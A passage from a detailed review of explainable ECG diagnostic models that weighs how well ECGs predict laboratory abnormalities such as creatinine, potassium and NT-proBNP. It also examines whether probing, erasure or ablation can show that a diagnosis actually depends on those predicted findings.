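Sui and colleagues kept the two networks separate because they expected the tasks to interfere with each other in a fully shared network. Fernandes and colleagues found training unstable when they combined their losses, which fits this concern, but DeepMind's shared network benefited from its auxiliary tests. Whether sharing helps probably depends on how closely the tasks are related, and forecasting creatinine is very closely related to predicting kidney injury. The gain in *PathCare* was modest, a relative improvement of at most 2.43 per cent in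 the area under the precision-recall curve. The researchers introduced the forecasts to improve prediction and did not present them as explanations.

### Replacement: computing the risk from the forecast

In *Beyond binary AKI classification*, Jonkers, Rouzé and colleagues (2026) forecast creatinine and urine output for intensive care patients, then apply the KDIGO criteria to the forecasts, instead of making a yes-or-no prediction of kidney injury. Their model predicts a full probability distribution for each quantity, which gives both the likely value and its uncertainty. Earlier work, including *Multivariable Serum Creatinine Forecasting for Acute Kidney Injury Detection* (Gille and colleagues, 2025), had also made creatinine the main target.

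A hypothetical patient shows how to calculate a risk from such a distribution. Her usual creatinine is 1.0, and stage 3, the most severe stage of kidney injury, begins at three times the usual level. The model's forecast for tomorrow has a median of 2.4 and follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on that scale. Based on creatinine alone, she has about a 23 per cent chance of reaching stage 3 and a 73 per cent chance of reaching at least stage 2, which begins at twice the usual level. If her doctor finds an old result showing that her usual level is really 0.8, the threshold for stage 3 drops to 2.4, and the probability can be updated to 50 per cent without running the network again.

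The model computes the risk from its forecasts of creatinine and urine output, so a substantially different forecast would leave the risk unchanged only by coincidence. For the same reason, the patient's dashboard can faithfully show how much of the risk comes from each. This breakdown may also matter for treatment. According to studies that Jonkers and colleagues cite, starting dialysis early was associated with more deaths among patients with very high creatinine who were still passing urine, while a long delay is unlikely to help those who pass very little.

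The researchers trained the model on 4,118 stays at one American hospital and tested it on later patients there and on three other datasets, from the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands. When predicting stage 3 injury 24 hours ahead, the model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.672 to 0.877, depending on the dataset. Conventional classifiers trained on the same features scored lower on every dataset, from 0.641 to 0.837. On one dataset, the classifier's probabilities matched the observed frequencies slightly more closely than the model's did. When the researchers changed how they estimated each patient's usual creatinine, their model remained accurate without retraining, while the classifier's performance fell more.

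These tests used past records from a selected group of patients. The researchers excluded short stays and patients with chronic kidney disease, among others, and kept about 5 to 27 per cent of stays, depending on the dataset. The forecasts also need explaining. They come from a large collection of decision trees that uses 124 features, and Jonkers and colleagues used importance scores and SHAP to find out which features mattered, much as Kim and colleagues had done for the risk itself.

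A model can compute a diagnosis of kidney injury from predicted findings, instead of predicting it directly, because KDIGO defines the condition by two quantities that a model can forecast. Doctors have no comparable formula for diagnosing heart failure from blood results. An ECG model that computed this diagnosis from predicted findings would have to learn from data how to combine them, as concept bottleneck models do.

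## How accurately can laboratory abnormalities be read from an ECG?

If a model gives "high creatinine" as a reason for a diagnosis but the patient's creatinine is normal, that reason is wrong, regardless of how the model reached the diagnosis. The risk of this error depends heavily on the blood test, because models can use an ECG to distinguish abnormal from normal results well for a few tests but do little better than chance for many others.

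Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Abnormality prediction and forecasting of laboratory values from electrocardiogram signals*, describe the final version of the laboratory model that Fernandes and colleagues used as a baseline. They built it from 385,480 ECGs of 127,994 adults in the Boston records. For each ECG and each blood test, they took the result closest in time to the recording, up to 60 minutes before or after, and labelled it normal or abnormal. They treated unordered tests as missing, not as normal.

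Besides the ECG, the model's inputs include age, sex, race, height, weight and body mass index, as well as temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure measured within 30 minutes of the recording. Its scores therefore do not show how accurately it could predict laboratory abnormalities from the ECG alone.

Of the 137 abnormalities the model covers, 24 had an AUROC above 0.7 with statistical confidence. The model predicted high NT-proBNP best, with an AUROC of 0.903, followed by high haemoglobin at 0.870. AUROCs were lower for more common abnormalities, at 0.788 for high creatinine, 0.771 for low haemoglobin and 0.719 for a low share of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. No potassium or calcium abnormality was among the 24, although doctors have long known that both minerals affect the ECG.

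Some of the high scores are very uncertain. The score for high albumin was 0.859, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.744 to 0.953 because very few patients have albumin that high.

Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff also forecast whether an abnormal result would appear within the next 30, 60 or 120 minutes. The scores were similar, for example 0.805 for high creatinine within two hours. A patient whose creatinine is already high will usually still have high creatinine two hours later, so these scores don't show that the model can anticipate a change. The researchers suggest next studying patients who go from normal to abnormal.

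### The ECG alone, in a second hospital

In *ECG-LabWAS*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave their model one lead of the twelve-lead ECG and no other data. They took a network already trained on 10.8 million ECGs and trained it further on emergency patients at Stanford. They then applied it unchanged to 115,921 patients in the Boston records. Of the 89 abnormalities they studied, 33 passed the same statistical tests in both hospitals and exceeded a lenient AUROC threshold of 0.60 in each.

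The table compares some of their results with those of Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, whose scores are in the second column. A dash marks an abnormality outside their list of 24. The two groups sometimes used different limits to define an abnormality, so small differences in scores mean little.

| Abnormality | 12 leads and patient data, Boston | One lead only, Stanford | One lead only, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
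| High NT-proBNP | 0.903 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| High creatinine | 0.788 | 0.755 | 0.731 |
| High urea nitrogen | 0.786 | 0.752 | 0.719 |
| Low albumin | 0.771 | 0.744 | 0.727 |
| Low haematocrit | 0.742 | 0.684 | 0.663 |
| Low potassium | – | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| High potassium | – | 0.715 | 0.637 |
| Low calcium | – | 0.683 | 0.658 |
| Low sodium | – | 0.657 | 0.631 |

In Boston, the single-lead model scored 0.04 to 0.08 lower than the model with all the extra data. The missing leads probably account for part of this gap. Palanchuk trained two NT-proBNP models with the same patient data, and the one-lead model scored 0.849 while the twelve-lead model scored 0.876. The missing patient data and the move to a new hospital could explain the rest of the gap.

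Scores changed much more for some tests than for others between Stanford and the new hospital in Boston. The score for high NT-proBNP barely changed, while the score for high potassium fell by 0.078.

A macro-average hides how much accuracy varies between abnormalities. Across the 88 abnormalities that Liu and colleagues could evaluate at Stanford, the mean AUROC was 0.614, although NT-proBNP reached 0.841 and other tests were near 0.5. The average of 0.701 that Fernandes and colleagues report has the same limitation, as does their average for diagnoses. The average would be about the same if half of the abnormalities scored 0.90 and half were at chance. A clinician who then saw "high NT-proBNP" and "low magnesium" on the same screen might have good reason to take the first seriously and ignore the second, but could not know this from the average.

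The score for a single test can depend on whether researchers count ECG segments or patients. *AnyECG-Lab* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reported an AUROC of 0.549 for high troponin I, a marker of heart damage. Liu and colleagues later obtained 0.769 with the same Stanford data and the same troponin limit. The earlier study counted every ten-second segment of the ECG, and 60 per cent of the segments were positive. The later study counted each patient once, and 11 per cent of the patients were positive. Patients with heart damage had probably spent longer on the monitor and so contributed more segments. The models also differed, so counting may not explain the whole gap.

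### Potassium, calcium and heart strain

Potassium has the most direct link to the ECG. Heart cells depend on the difference between potassium levels inside and outside them to recover after each beat. When potassium in the blood rises, the cells recover faster, and the T wave can become tall and narrow. At higher levels, the electrical signal also travels more slowly, which widens the QRS complex. Low potassium tends to flatten the T wave.

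Doctors cannot rely on seeing these signs. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation*, a review of 33 studies, Kaur, Gill and colleagues (2026) note that heart disease, drugs and the timing of the disturbance all affect them. Peaked T waves also often appear late, according to *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*.

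Neural networks seem to detect subtler changes. In the studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, AUROCs for high potassium were often between the high 0.8s and the mid 0.9s. But they judged only four of the 33 studies to have a low risk of bias. Some studies, for example, used artificially balanced groups of patients, which can make a model look more useful than it would be on a ward.

These scores are still far above the 0.637 that Liu and colleagues found in Boston. How each study defined "high" potassium may explain some of the difference. Xiao and colleagues counted any value above 5.0 millimoles per litre, which includes patients just over the threshold whose ECGs may be entirely ordinary, and obtained 0.678. Von Bachmann, Gedon and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating regression and probabilistic methods for ECG-based electrolyte prediction*, counted only values above 5.5 and obtained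 0.892, though they also had more leads.

Von Bachmann and colleagues mainly wanted to predict the concentration itself. They used ECGs recorded within an hour of a blood test at six emergency departments in the Stockholm area, with up to 295,606 ECGs for a single test. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.58 for potassium, 0.35 for creatinine, 0.27 for calcium and 0.22 for sodium. For potassium, the model's mean squared error was about 31 per cent lower than that from predicting the average for everyone. For calcium and sodium, the model had learned to do little more than predict the average. The researchers think the model is unlikely to have much practical use for calcium, sodium or creatinine.

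The calcium result is surprising at first, because calcium has a known effect on the ECG. Calcium flowing into heart cells sustains each contraction, and low calcium in the blood prolongs this phase. This lengthens the QT interval, the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, while high calcium shortens it. But the body controls calcium tightly. About 95 per cent of the patients had values between 2.03 and 2.55 millimoles per litre, and von Bachmann and colleagues suggest that changes within this range may affect the ECG too little to detect. They also had less than half as many calcium measurements as potassium measurements.

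This narrow range makes the model's errors misleadingly small. Its average error was 0.088 for calcium, compared with 0.285 for potassium, but someone without an ECG could do about as well on calcium by always guessing 2.29.

Models probably predict NT-proBNP so well because strain on the heart both raises its level in the blood and changes the ECG. When the heart muscle stretches under strain, its cells make a protein that splits into an active hormone, BNP, and an inactive fragment, NT-proBNP. The same strain can enlarge the heart's chambers and disturb its rhythm, which shows on the ECG. As far as anyone knows, NT-proBNP itself does not alter the ECG. Models also predict BNP well, with an AUROC of 0.89 in *CardioCLIP* and a correlation of 0.766 on a logarithmic scale in *Identifying heart failure dynamics using multi-point electrocardiograms and deep learning*.

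Exact NT-proBNP values remain difficult to predict. Palanchuk's twelve-lead model was wrong by 514 picograms per millilitre on average, which is more than the 400 at which British guidelines recommend referring patients with suspected heart failure for further assessment. NT-proBNP also rises with age and poor kidney function, so a high value does not always mean heart failure.

### Age, sex and general illness

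For many other tests, an ECG may predict the result through patient characteristics that have little to do with the test itself, such as age. Networks can estimate age from an ECG, and many blood results change with it. As an invented example, suppose that two-thirds of patients with high creatinine are over 65, compared with one-third of the rest. A model that used only whether each patient was over 65, and ranked patients in the same age group at random, would have an AUROC of 0.67, not far below the 0.731 for high creatinine in Boston.

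Sex could matter even more for some tests because of how researchers define the labels. The reference limits in the Boston records vary between patients, but Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff used the median limit for everyone, which they list as a limitation. Their limit for low haemoglobin is 13.7 grams per decilitre, and many healthy women fall below that. A model can therefore improve its score for "low haemoglobin" by identifying women.

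Neither Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff nor Liu and colleagues report a baseline that uses only age and sex, which would show how much of each score comes from those two inputs. If such a baseline reached 0.75 for high creatinine, most of the 0.788 would reflect what the clinician already knows about the patient, whereas a baseline of 0.55 would suggest that the other inputs contributed most of the predictive performance.

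The closest comparison comes from an earlier exploratory study by Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff. Their model adds up the outputs of very simple decision trees, each of which checks one condition on one variable, such as whether the patient is older than a certain age. Using age, sex, race, vital signs and nine standard ECG measurements, it reached 0.738 for high creatinine, 0.741 for low haemoglobin and 0.866 for high NT-proBNP. These scores are only 0.03 to 0.05 below those of the deep network with the full ECG, and even that difference may not come entirely from the ECG, because the deep network also received height and weight.

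Many scores may also partly reflect how ill the patient is. Liu and colleagues found that their model's predictions of different abnormalities were, on average, about twice as strongly correlated with each other as the abnormalities were in real blood tests. For example, the correlation between high anion gap (a sign of excess acid in the blood) and high variation in red blood cell size was 0.07 in the blood tests but 0.59 in the predictions. A single component accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in the 33 scores, and the researchers suggest that it represents severity of illness.

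They then checked whether each of the 33 scores was the best predictor of its own abnormality, and found that only 19 were. For example, the model's score for low chloride predicted low sodium better than its score for low sodium did. The scores for low potassium, high NT-proBNP, high troponin and high creatinine were more specific to their own abnormalities. The creatinine score still had an AUROC of 0.661 among patients with normal urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function, so it provided some information beyond urea nitrogen.

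In *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram*, Hughes, Theurer and colleagues trained a network to detect 1,243 diseases and other conditions and found a similar overlap. The network detected 37 conditions outside the heart especially well, but its outputs for four diseases were enough to detect 35 of those 37.

When Liu and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours between the ECG and the blood test, instead of one hour, the average score for the 33 abnormalities fell only from 0.686 to 0.682. Some blood levels can change a good deal in a day, so this is another hint that the model may be responding to something more lasting. The evidence is weak, though, because the wider window added only about a quarter more samples.

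For the woman in the emergency department, a list of five predicted abnormalities might therefore amount to a single prediction that she is seriously ill, even though it would look like five reasons for her diagnosis.

### What an AUROC of 0.70 means for a patient

AUROC measures how well a model ranks pairs of patients, but a clinician looking at a single finding for one patient needs to know how often such findings are correct. This is the precision, known in medicine as the positive predictive value.

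We can convert an AUROC into a sensitivity and specificity if we assume that the model's scores are normally distributed, with the same spread, in patients with and without the abnormality. If the two groups' average scores lie d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Fernandes and colleagues' laboratory-prediction head has an average AUROC of 0.701, which gives a d of about 0.75. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the model's sensitivity and its specificity (the share of patients without the abnormality whom it correctly clears) are both Φ(d/2), or about 65 per cent.

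If 10 of 100 patients have the abnormality, the model flags 6 or 7 of them, along with about 32 of the other 90. Only about 17 per cent of the roughly 38 flagged patients have the abnormality, so if the finding were given as a reason for a diagnosis, it would be false for five out of six of them.

A stricter threshold helps only a little. If the model correctly cleared 90 per cent of patients without the abnormality, it would flag about 12 patients, of whom 3 would have it, and miss the other 7 who have it.

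Better models also produce many false alarms when an abnormality is uncommon. Keramas, Didagelos and colleagues combined nine studies of high potassium in *Meta-Analysis on the Diagnostic Performance of AI in ECG for Hyperkalemia Detection* and found a sensitivity of 86 per cent and a specificity of 75 per cent. If 10 of 100 patients had high potassium, such a model would flag about 31 patients, of whom 8 or 9 would have it.

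Published predictive values can also be confusing. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Non-invasive hemoglobin estimation with outcome prediction via deep learning analysis*, trained a network to estimate haemoglobin from ECGs and tested it at a second hospital. For haemoglobin of 10 or below, they report an AUROC of 0.824, a sensitivity of 71.0 per cent, a specificity of 77.4 per cent and a positive predictive value of 19.7 per cent. But they also report that 22.6 per cent of the patients had haemoglobin that low, and with that sensitivity and specificity the predictive value would be about 48 per cent. The published value fits a prevalence of 7.2 per cent, which is the share they give for haemoglobin of 8 or below, so they may have mixed up the two definitions. The difference matters to clinicians because a prediction of anaemia would be right about half the time with the higher value,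 but only a fifth of the time with the published one.

### Only some patients have a test result

Researchers can train and test these models only on patients whose doctors ordered the blood test. In the Boston data of Liu and colleagues, 105,986 of the 115,921 patients had a creatinine result from around the time of an ECG. Only 13,621 had an NT-proBNP result, because doctors mostly order that test when they suspect heart failure. Of those results, 84.6 per cent were high.

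Predictive value depends on how common an abnormality is, so the figure for these patients is a poor guide to other groups. Under the same assumptions as before, an AUROC of 0.838 gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 76 per cent. With 84.6 per cent of patients abnormal, a prediction of high NT-proBNP would be right about 94 per cent of the time. If a hospital ran the model on every ECG and only 10 per cent of patients had high NT-proBNP, the same prediction would be right about 26 per cent of the time.

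Sensitivity and specificity might change as well. Doctors tend to order a test when they are unsure, so the untested patients may include many healthy people whom a model could easily rank below the sick ones. But the model may also have learned patterns that hold only among patients with suspected heart failure. Treating missing results as missing leaves the untested patients out of both training and testing, so it does not solve this problem. Researchers would have to draw blood from a group of patients regardless of what their doctors suspected to solve it.

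Selective testing also affects calibration. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed rates, so that about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20 per cent probability of an abnormality have it. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Liu and colleagues, for instance, gave rare abnormalities extra weight during training, which tends to push the predicted probabilities of those abnormalities above the true rates.

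To turn the model's scores into yes-or-no findings, the researchers set the threshold for high C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, to match how often it was high among tested patients at Stanford. In Boston, the model then labelled about 60 per cent of all admissions as having high C-reactive protein, although most of them had not had the test.

By contrast, the model labelled too few white blood cell counts abnormal. It did so for 28 per cent of ECGs from intensive care patients, while blood tests showed that 52 per cent were abnormal. The model and the blood tests agreed only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance, even though the AUROC for a high count across all Boston patients was 0.692.

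Few researchers report calibration, as Kaur and colleagues found for potassium. Calibration matters most when a clinician sees the model's findings, because "high creatinine" looks the same whether its predicted probability is 17 or 90 per cent. Showing the probability would help only if the hospital had first checked it against blood tests from its own patients.

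## Does predicting a laboratory abnormality show that the diagnosis depends on it?

A laboratory head might label every patient's creatinine correctly and still reveal nothing about how the model diagnosed heart failure. Two outputs can come from the same embedding and rise and fall together across thousands of patients without either affecting the other.

### A perfect prediction that explains nothing

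Suppose the embedding consists of two numbers: h₁, which measures how enlarged the heart is, and h₂, which measures how poorly the kidneys work. Across patients, both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6 because heart and kidney disease often occur together. The diagnosis head computes the heart-failure score as 2·h₁, and a patient's creatinine is high whenever h₂ is above 0.

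A laboratory head that uses h₂ identifies high creatinine perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its score also has a correlation of 0.6 with the heart-failure score. Patients with high creatinine average about 0.96 on the heart-failure score, while the others average about −0.96. A clinician who used this model regularly would see the two findings together so often that one would seem to explain the other.

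But the heart-failure score does not depend on h₂. A patient with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1 has a score of 2. If h₂ dropped to −1, the "high creatinine" message would disappear and the score would still be 2. We therefore cannot tell whether one output depends on another by measuring the correlation between them.

Correlation alone can also produce respectable accuracy. Ranking these patients by their heart-failure score would predict high creatinine with an AUROC of about 0.78, although the score contains only h₁. That is higher than the average of 0.701 that Fernandes and colleagues report for their laboratory head.

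Training a laboratory head can even add the information that the head later uses. Suppose an encoder trained only on heart failure produces only h₁. If researchers then train it to predict high creatinine, it will also learn to produce h₂, because that reduces the new loss. The laboratory head will work, but only because of training done after the diagnosis head was finished. This could have happened in Fernandes and colleagues' model, since their description suggests that the encoder changed while it learned to predict abnormalities.

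### Probes can find what a model cannot use

Researchers who study language models have examined this problem closely because they often use probes to find out what a network has learned. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can recover a property that is useless for the network's task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. They built a training set of 69,652 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many ordinary pairs with mixed tenses.

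They then froze the networks and trained probes to distinguish past from present tense. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.9 per cent of the time when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8 per cent when it had been trained on the past tense alone. The results were similar for other types of network, and for probes that predicted whether the subject or the object of a sentence was singular or plural. The largest difference was less than 3 percentage points.

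Much of this information came from the lists of numbers representing individual words that each network started with, which had been learned from other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random numbers instead, the accuracy of one tense probe fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent, still above chance. Similarly, the ECG model's first training stage matches ECGs to patient records before the model uses any diagnoses. Information from that stage could remain in the embedding whether or not the diagnosis head uses it.

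A probe can also succeed by memorising. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), describes a control for this by Hewitt and Liang (2019). They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, the embeddings cannot contain them, and the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They subtracted the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on the real property and called the result selectivity. Simple linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity.

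The difference can be small. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) cites a probe that scored 97.5 per cent on the real property and 91.9 per cent on random labels. Language probes can memorise random labels because the same words appear in training and test sentences. Memorisation should matter less for laboratory heads, because researchers normally test a head on new patients whose creatinine it cannot have memorised. A more useful control for ECGs would be a probe on an encoder with random weights. Its accuracy would show how much information about the abnormality survives almost any processing of the signal.

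Such controls cannot fix what Belinkov calls a main limitation of probing. Researchers train the probe separately, after training the model, and the probe's accuracy describes only the embedding. The measurement does not involve the model's output, so it cannot show whether that output depends on the property. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) write that probing measures "information availability in a representation, not causal use".

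### Race and sex in chest X-rays

In medical imaging, this question has mostly concerned race and sex. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. They also showed that a probe could recover race from a network trained only to detect disease, and concluded that such networks risk using race in their diagnoses.

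Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, questioned the inference from prediction to dependence with an example about coloured shapes. Suppose a network describes each shape by two numbers and has learned to separate blue shapes from orange ones. Colour depends on the sum of the numbers and shape on their difference, so the network needs both numbers to identify colour. A probe could then use the same two numbers to separate crosses from circles perfectly, even though shape is irrelevant to colour. The probe would be equally accurate if all the crosses were blue and all the circles orange, but then nobody could tell whether the network used colour or shape.

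Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses the probed information. They compare probing to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. This slightly overstates the sensitivity of probing, because a simple probe can miss information that a more complex diagnosis head could extract.

They then probed real networks for race. In an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021), they report these AUROCs for distinguishing each group from the other two:

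| What the encoder learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The encoder trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it could not have learned to recognise race in one. The probe still predicted race about as well with this encoder as with the encoders trained to detect disease. The probe's AUROC for sex was above 0.90 with the photograph encoder, the encoder trained on all patients and one trained only on men.

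Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together, which closely resembles adding a laboratory head. The extra training made race and sex easier to recover, with average AUROCs about 0.17 and 0.07 higher, respectively, than those of probes on the disease-only network. Disease detection barely changed. On one dataset, for example, the AUROC for an X-ray with no abnormal finding went from 0.87 to 0.86.

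The researchers then looked for the directions in which the joint network's embeddings varied most. Sex accounted for most of the variation in the strongest direction. Disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mostly in the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles, which suggests that the network's disease output depended little on what the network had learned about sex and race.

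But the researchers don't rule out such use. They examined the directions partly by eye, which could miss weak links, and statistical tests did find some associations between race and the disease outputs. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which covers X-rays, eye images and skin images, is less reassuring. It argues that encoding demographic information leads to unequal performance between groups.

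### Removing the information

Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses information by removing it from the embedding and checking whether the main output changes. Elazar and colleagues (2021) did this with language models, as Truong recounts. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could predict the property. Removing any directions can damage an embedding, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They found that a probe's accuracy for a property did not correlate with how much the model's task performance fell when they removed that property.

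In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach on 230,697 X-rays from the Boston hospital that also supplied the ECGs for Fernandes and colleagues. They studied six networks, 24 patient characteristics and ten X-ray findings. For each characteristic, they subtracted the part of the embedding that a linear model could predict from that characteristic. They then trained a new linear classifier for each finding on what was left and measured how far its AUROC fell.

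The characteristics that were easiest to recover were not the ones whose removal mattered most. A probe recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing sex reduced the AUROC for the findings by less than 0.001 on average. The probe AUROC for race was 0.83, and removing race caused a fall of 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to recover, at 0.774, but removing it caused the largest fall, 0.018. Acute kidney injury and anaemia, which doctors diagnose from blood tests, were also among the five characteristics whose removal caused the largest falls.

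These results do not show that the networks used information about heart failure. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so they measured how well a classifier performs without the characteristic, not how much the original classifier relied on it. Performance fell more when the characteristic and the finding were strongly associated among the patients, and the strength of that association explained about half of the variation in the size of the fall. Heart failure can cause fluid to build up in the lungs, so removing traces of heart failure from an embedding probably also removes some of the evidence of fluid. The researchers call their measure associational for this reason.

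Removal can also be incomplete. After the researchers removed information about sex with a linear method, a more complex probe still recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.97. A diagnosis head with several layers might be able to use what remained, although a linear head could not. When the researchers repeated the experiment on five characteristics with a non-linear method and a random-direction control, the characteristics stayed in the same order.

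### How erasure can mislead

The two-number example shows how erasure can suggest dependence where none exists. A common method is to calculate the average embedding of patients with high creatinine and of patients without it, then remove the direction that joins the two averages. Because h₁ tends to be high when h₂ is high, the averages differ in both numbers, and the direction is (0.6, 1). Removing it means subtracting from each embedding h = (h₁, h₂) the part that lies along that direction:

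h′ = h − [(0.6·h₁ + h₂) / 1.36] · (0.6, 1)

The 1.36 is the squared length of the direction, 0.6² + 1². The diagnosis head still doubles the first number, but the erasure has changed that number, and the heart-failure score becomes

2·h₁′ ≈ 1.47·h₁ − 0.88·h₂

The new score depends on h₂, which the original score did not use. For the patient with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, the score falls from 2 to 0.59. A researcher might conclude that creatinine accounted for 70 per cent of her diagnosis, even though the diagnosis head never used it. For a patient with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −1, the score would rise from 2 to 2.35.

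The erasure did remove what it was meant to remove, because the new embedding contains no information about creatinine. But heart size is itself a clue to creatinine in these patients, so the method also had to remove part of h₁. Other methods give different answers for the same patient:

| What the researchers remove | Heart-failure score | AUROC for high creatinine from what remains |
|---|---|---|
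| Nothing | 2 | 1 |
| h₂ only | 2 | 0.78 |
| The direction between the averages | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| One classifier's direction after another, until none works | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing only h₂ correctly shows that the diagnosis does not depend on h₂, but leaves the clue in h₁. The repeated method that Elazar and colleagues used would remove h₂ and then h₁, because h₁ still predicts creatinine. That would leave nothing of the embedding, so every patient would have a heart-failure score of 0.

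Truong cites a principle from Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) that a good intervention changes one factor and leaves the others as intact as possible. In the example, that means removing only h₂. Researchers cannot do this directly in a real network because they don't know in advance which direction corresponds to h₂. The choice between (0, 1) and (0.6, 1) also matters for concept activation vectors, which use such directions to test a model's sensitivity.

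A random-direction control does not solve this problem. In an embedding of several hundred numbers, removing one random direction would hardly change the heart-failure score, so the creatinine direction would look important by comparison. But so would the direction for anything else that correlates with heart size. A stricter control would remove the direction for something that correlates with heart size as strongly as creatinine does but is unrelated to the kidneys.

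Truong used this kind of control when matching networks that would respond alike to a change in training. Detailed internal measurements seemed to improve the matching by 16.1 per cent over two simple ones. Truong then shuffled the detailed measurements between training runs but preserved their statistical relationship with the simple ones. The improvement was at least as large in 30 per cent of the shuffled versions, so the original result was not convincing. For the ECG model, researchers could invent a label that depends on age and sex exactly as high creatinine does but is otherwise random. If erasing this label changed the heart-failure score as much as erasing creatinine did, the creatinine result would be little evidence that the score depends on creatinine itself.

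### Making the information stronger or weaker

Researchers can also train several models that contain different amounts of the information, instead of removing it from a finished model. Brown and colleagues (2023) do this in a method they call shortcut testing. They add a head that predicts a characteristic such as age, and vary how its errors affect the shared encoder. Training can either reward the encoder for making age easy to predict or penalise it for doing so. They then check whether the disease predictions change as the models encode age more strongly, and especially whether performance becomes more unequal between age groups. A consistent relationship suggests that the models use age as a shortcut.

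Applied to creatinine, the method would produce a series of ECG models, from one that barely encodes creatinine to one that encodes it strongly. In the two-number example, making h₂ clearer would leave the heart-failure score at 2·h₁. At the weak end of the series, removing all information about creatinine would also remove part of h₁, which would make the diagnoses worse. A change in the diagnoses at that end would therefore be ambiguous in the same way as a change after erasure.

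The method also compares separately trained models, so it can show whether a way of training tends to produce models that rely on creatinine, but not whether a particular model relied on it for the woman in the emergency department. Kim and colleagues add that Brown and colleagues did not compare the size of the shortcut across several characteristics.

Unequal performance across racial groups does not prove that a model uses race. In the X-ray study by Kim and colleagues, the average AUROC gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values was 0.071 before the researchers removed race from the embeddings and 0.070 after. They suggest that the gap comes mainly from differences in how often the findings occur in each group and how they appear on an X-ray. However, this result covers only information about race that a linear classifier could use.

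### Switching off one feature of an ECG model

In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model uses a finding, working with an ECG encoder that other researchers had trained on data from about 1.7 million people. The encoder represents each tenth of a second of each lead with 768 numbers, and a single number can respond to several unrelated features of the signal. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild these numbers from a dictionary of 8,192 features that they call atoms. It uses only about 128 atoms at a time, which encourages each one to represent something specific. For example, one atom responds to premature beats from the heart's main pumping chambers and detects them with an AUROC of 0.90.

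The researchers then ran an ablation audit, which tests a component by switching it off, on four targets: left bundle branch block (a fault in the heart's electrical wiring), a wide QRS complex, age, and death within a year. For each target, they trained a linear predictor on the original embedding and found the atom that contributed most to its score. Then, for 80 ECGs that were confidently positive for the target, they gradually reduced that atom to zero, rebuilt the embedding and ran the unchanged predictor on it.

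The scores fell steadily. At zero, the log-odds had fallen by 0.62 for left bundle branch block, 0.40 for a wide QRS complex, 0.36 for age and 0.27 for death. A fall of 0.62 would reduce a predicted probability of 90 per cent to about 83 per cent. For comparison, the researchers switched off a random atom of similar frequency and strength, and an atom for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), but neither changed the scores.

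This test has an advantage over the X-ray study by Kim and colleagues because Duan and colleagues did not retrain the predictor after changing the embedding. But their design determined every result in advance except the one for the random atom. With a linear predictor, switching off the atom that adds most to a score must lower the score by exactly the amount that atom added. The researchers also chose the atrial fibrillation atom to be at right angles to the predictor's direction, so removing it could not affect the score.

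The audit shows how much one atom can contribute, but the researchers chose the target atoms for their effect, so an atom chosen for its clinical meaning might not matter. They also fitted the four predictors themselves rather than testing the diagnosis head of an existing clinical model, and none of the targets was a laboratory abnormality.

A similar audit could test the "high creatinine" explanation. Researchers would find the atom that best matches measured creatinine, without looking at its effect on the heart-failure score. They would then switch it off and record how much the score changes. For comparison, they would do the same with other atoms that correlate equally strongly with heart failure but not with creatinine. A much larger change for the creatinine atom would be good evidence that the diagnosis uses that information. Switching off the atom would also show how much it contributed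 to the woman's own heart-failure score.

### Two simple checks

Researchers could also run two checks without access to the model's internals. Nobody seems to have published either check for a model whose diagnoses are explained by predicted abnormalities, so the argument for them is theoretical.

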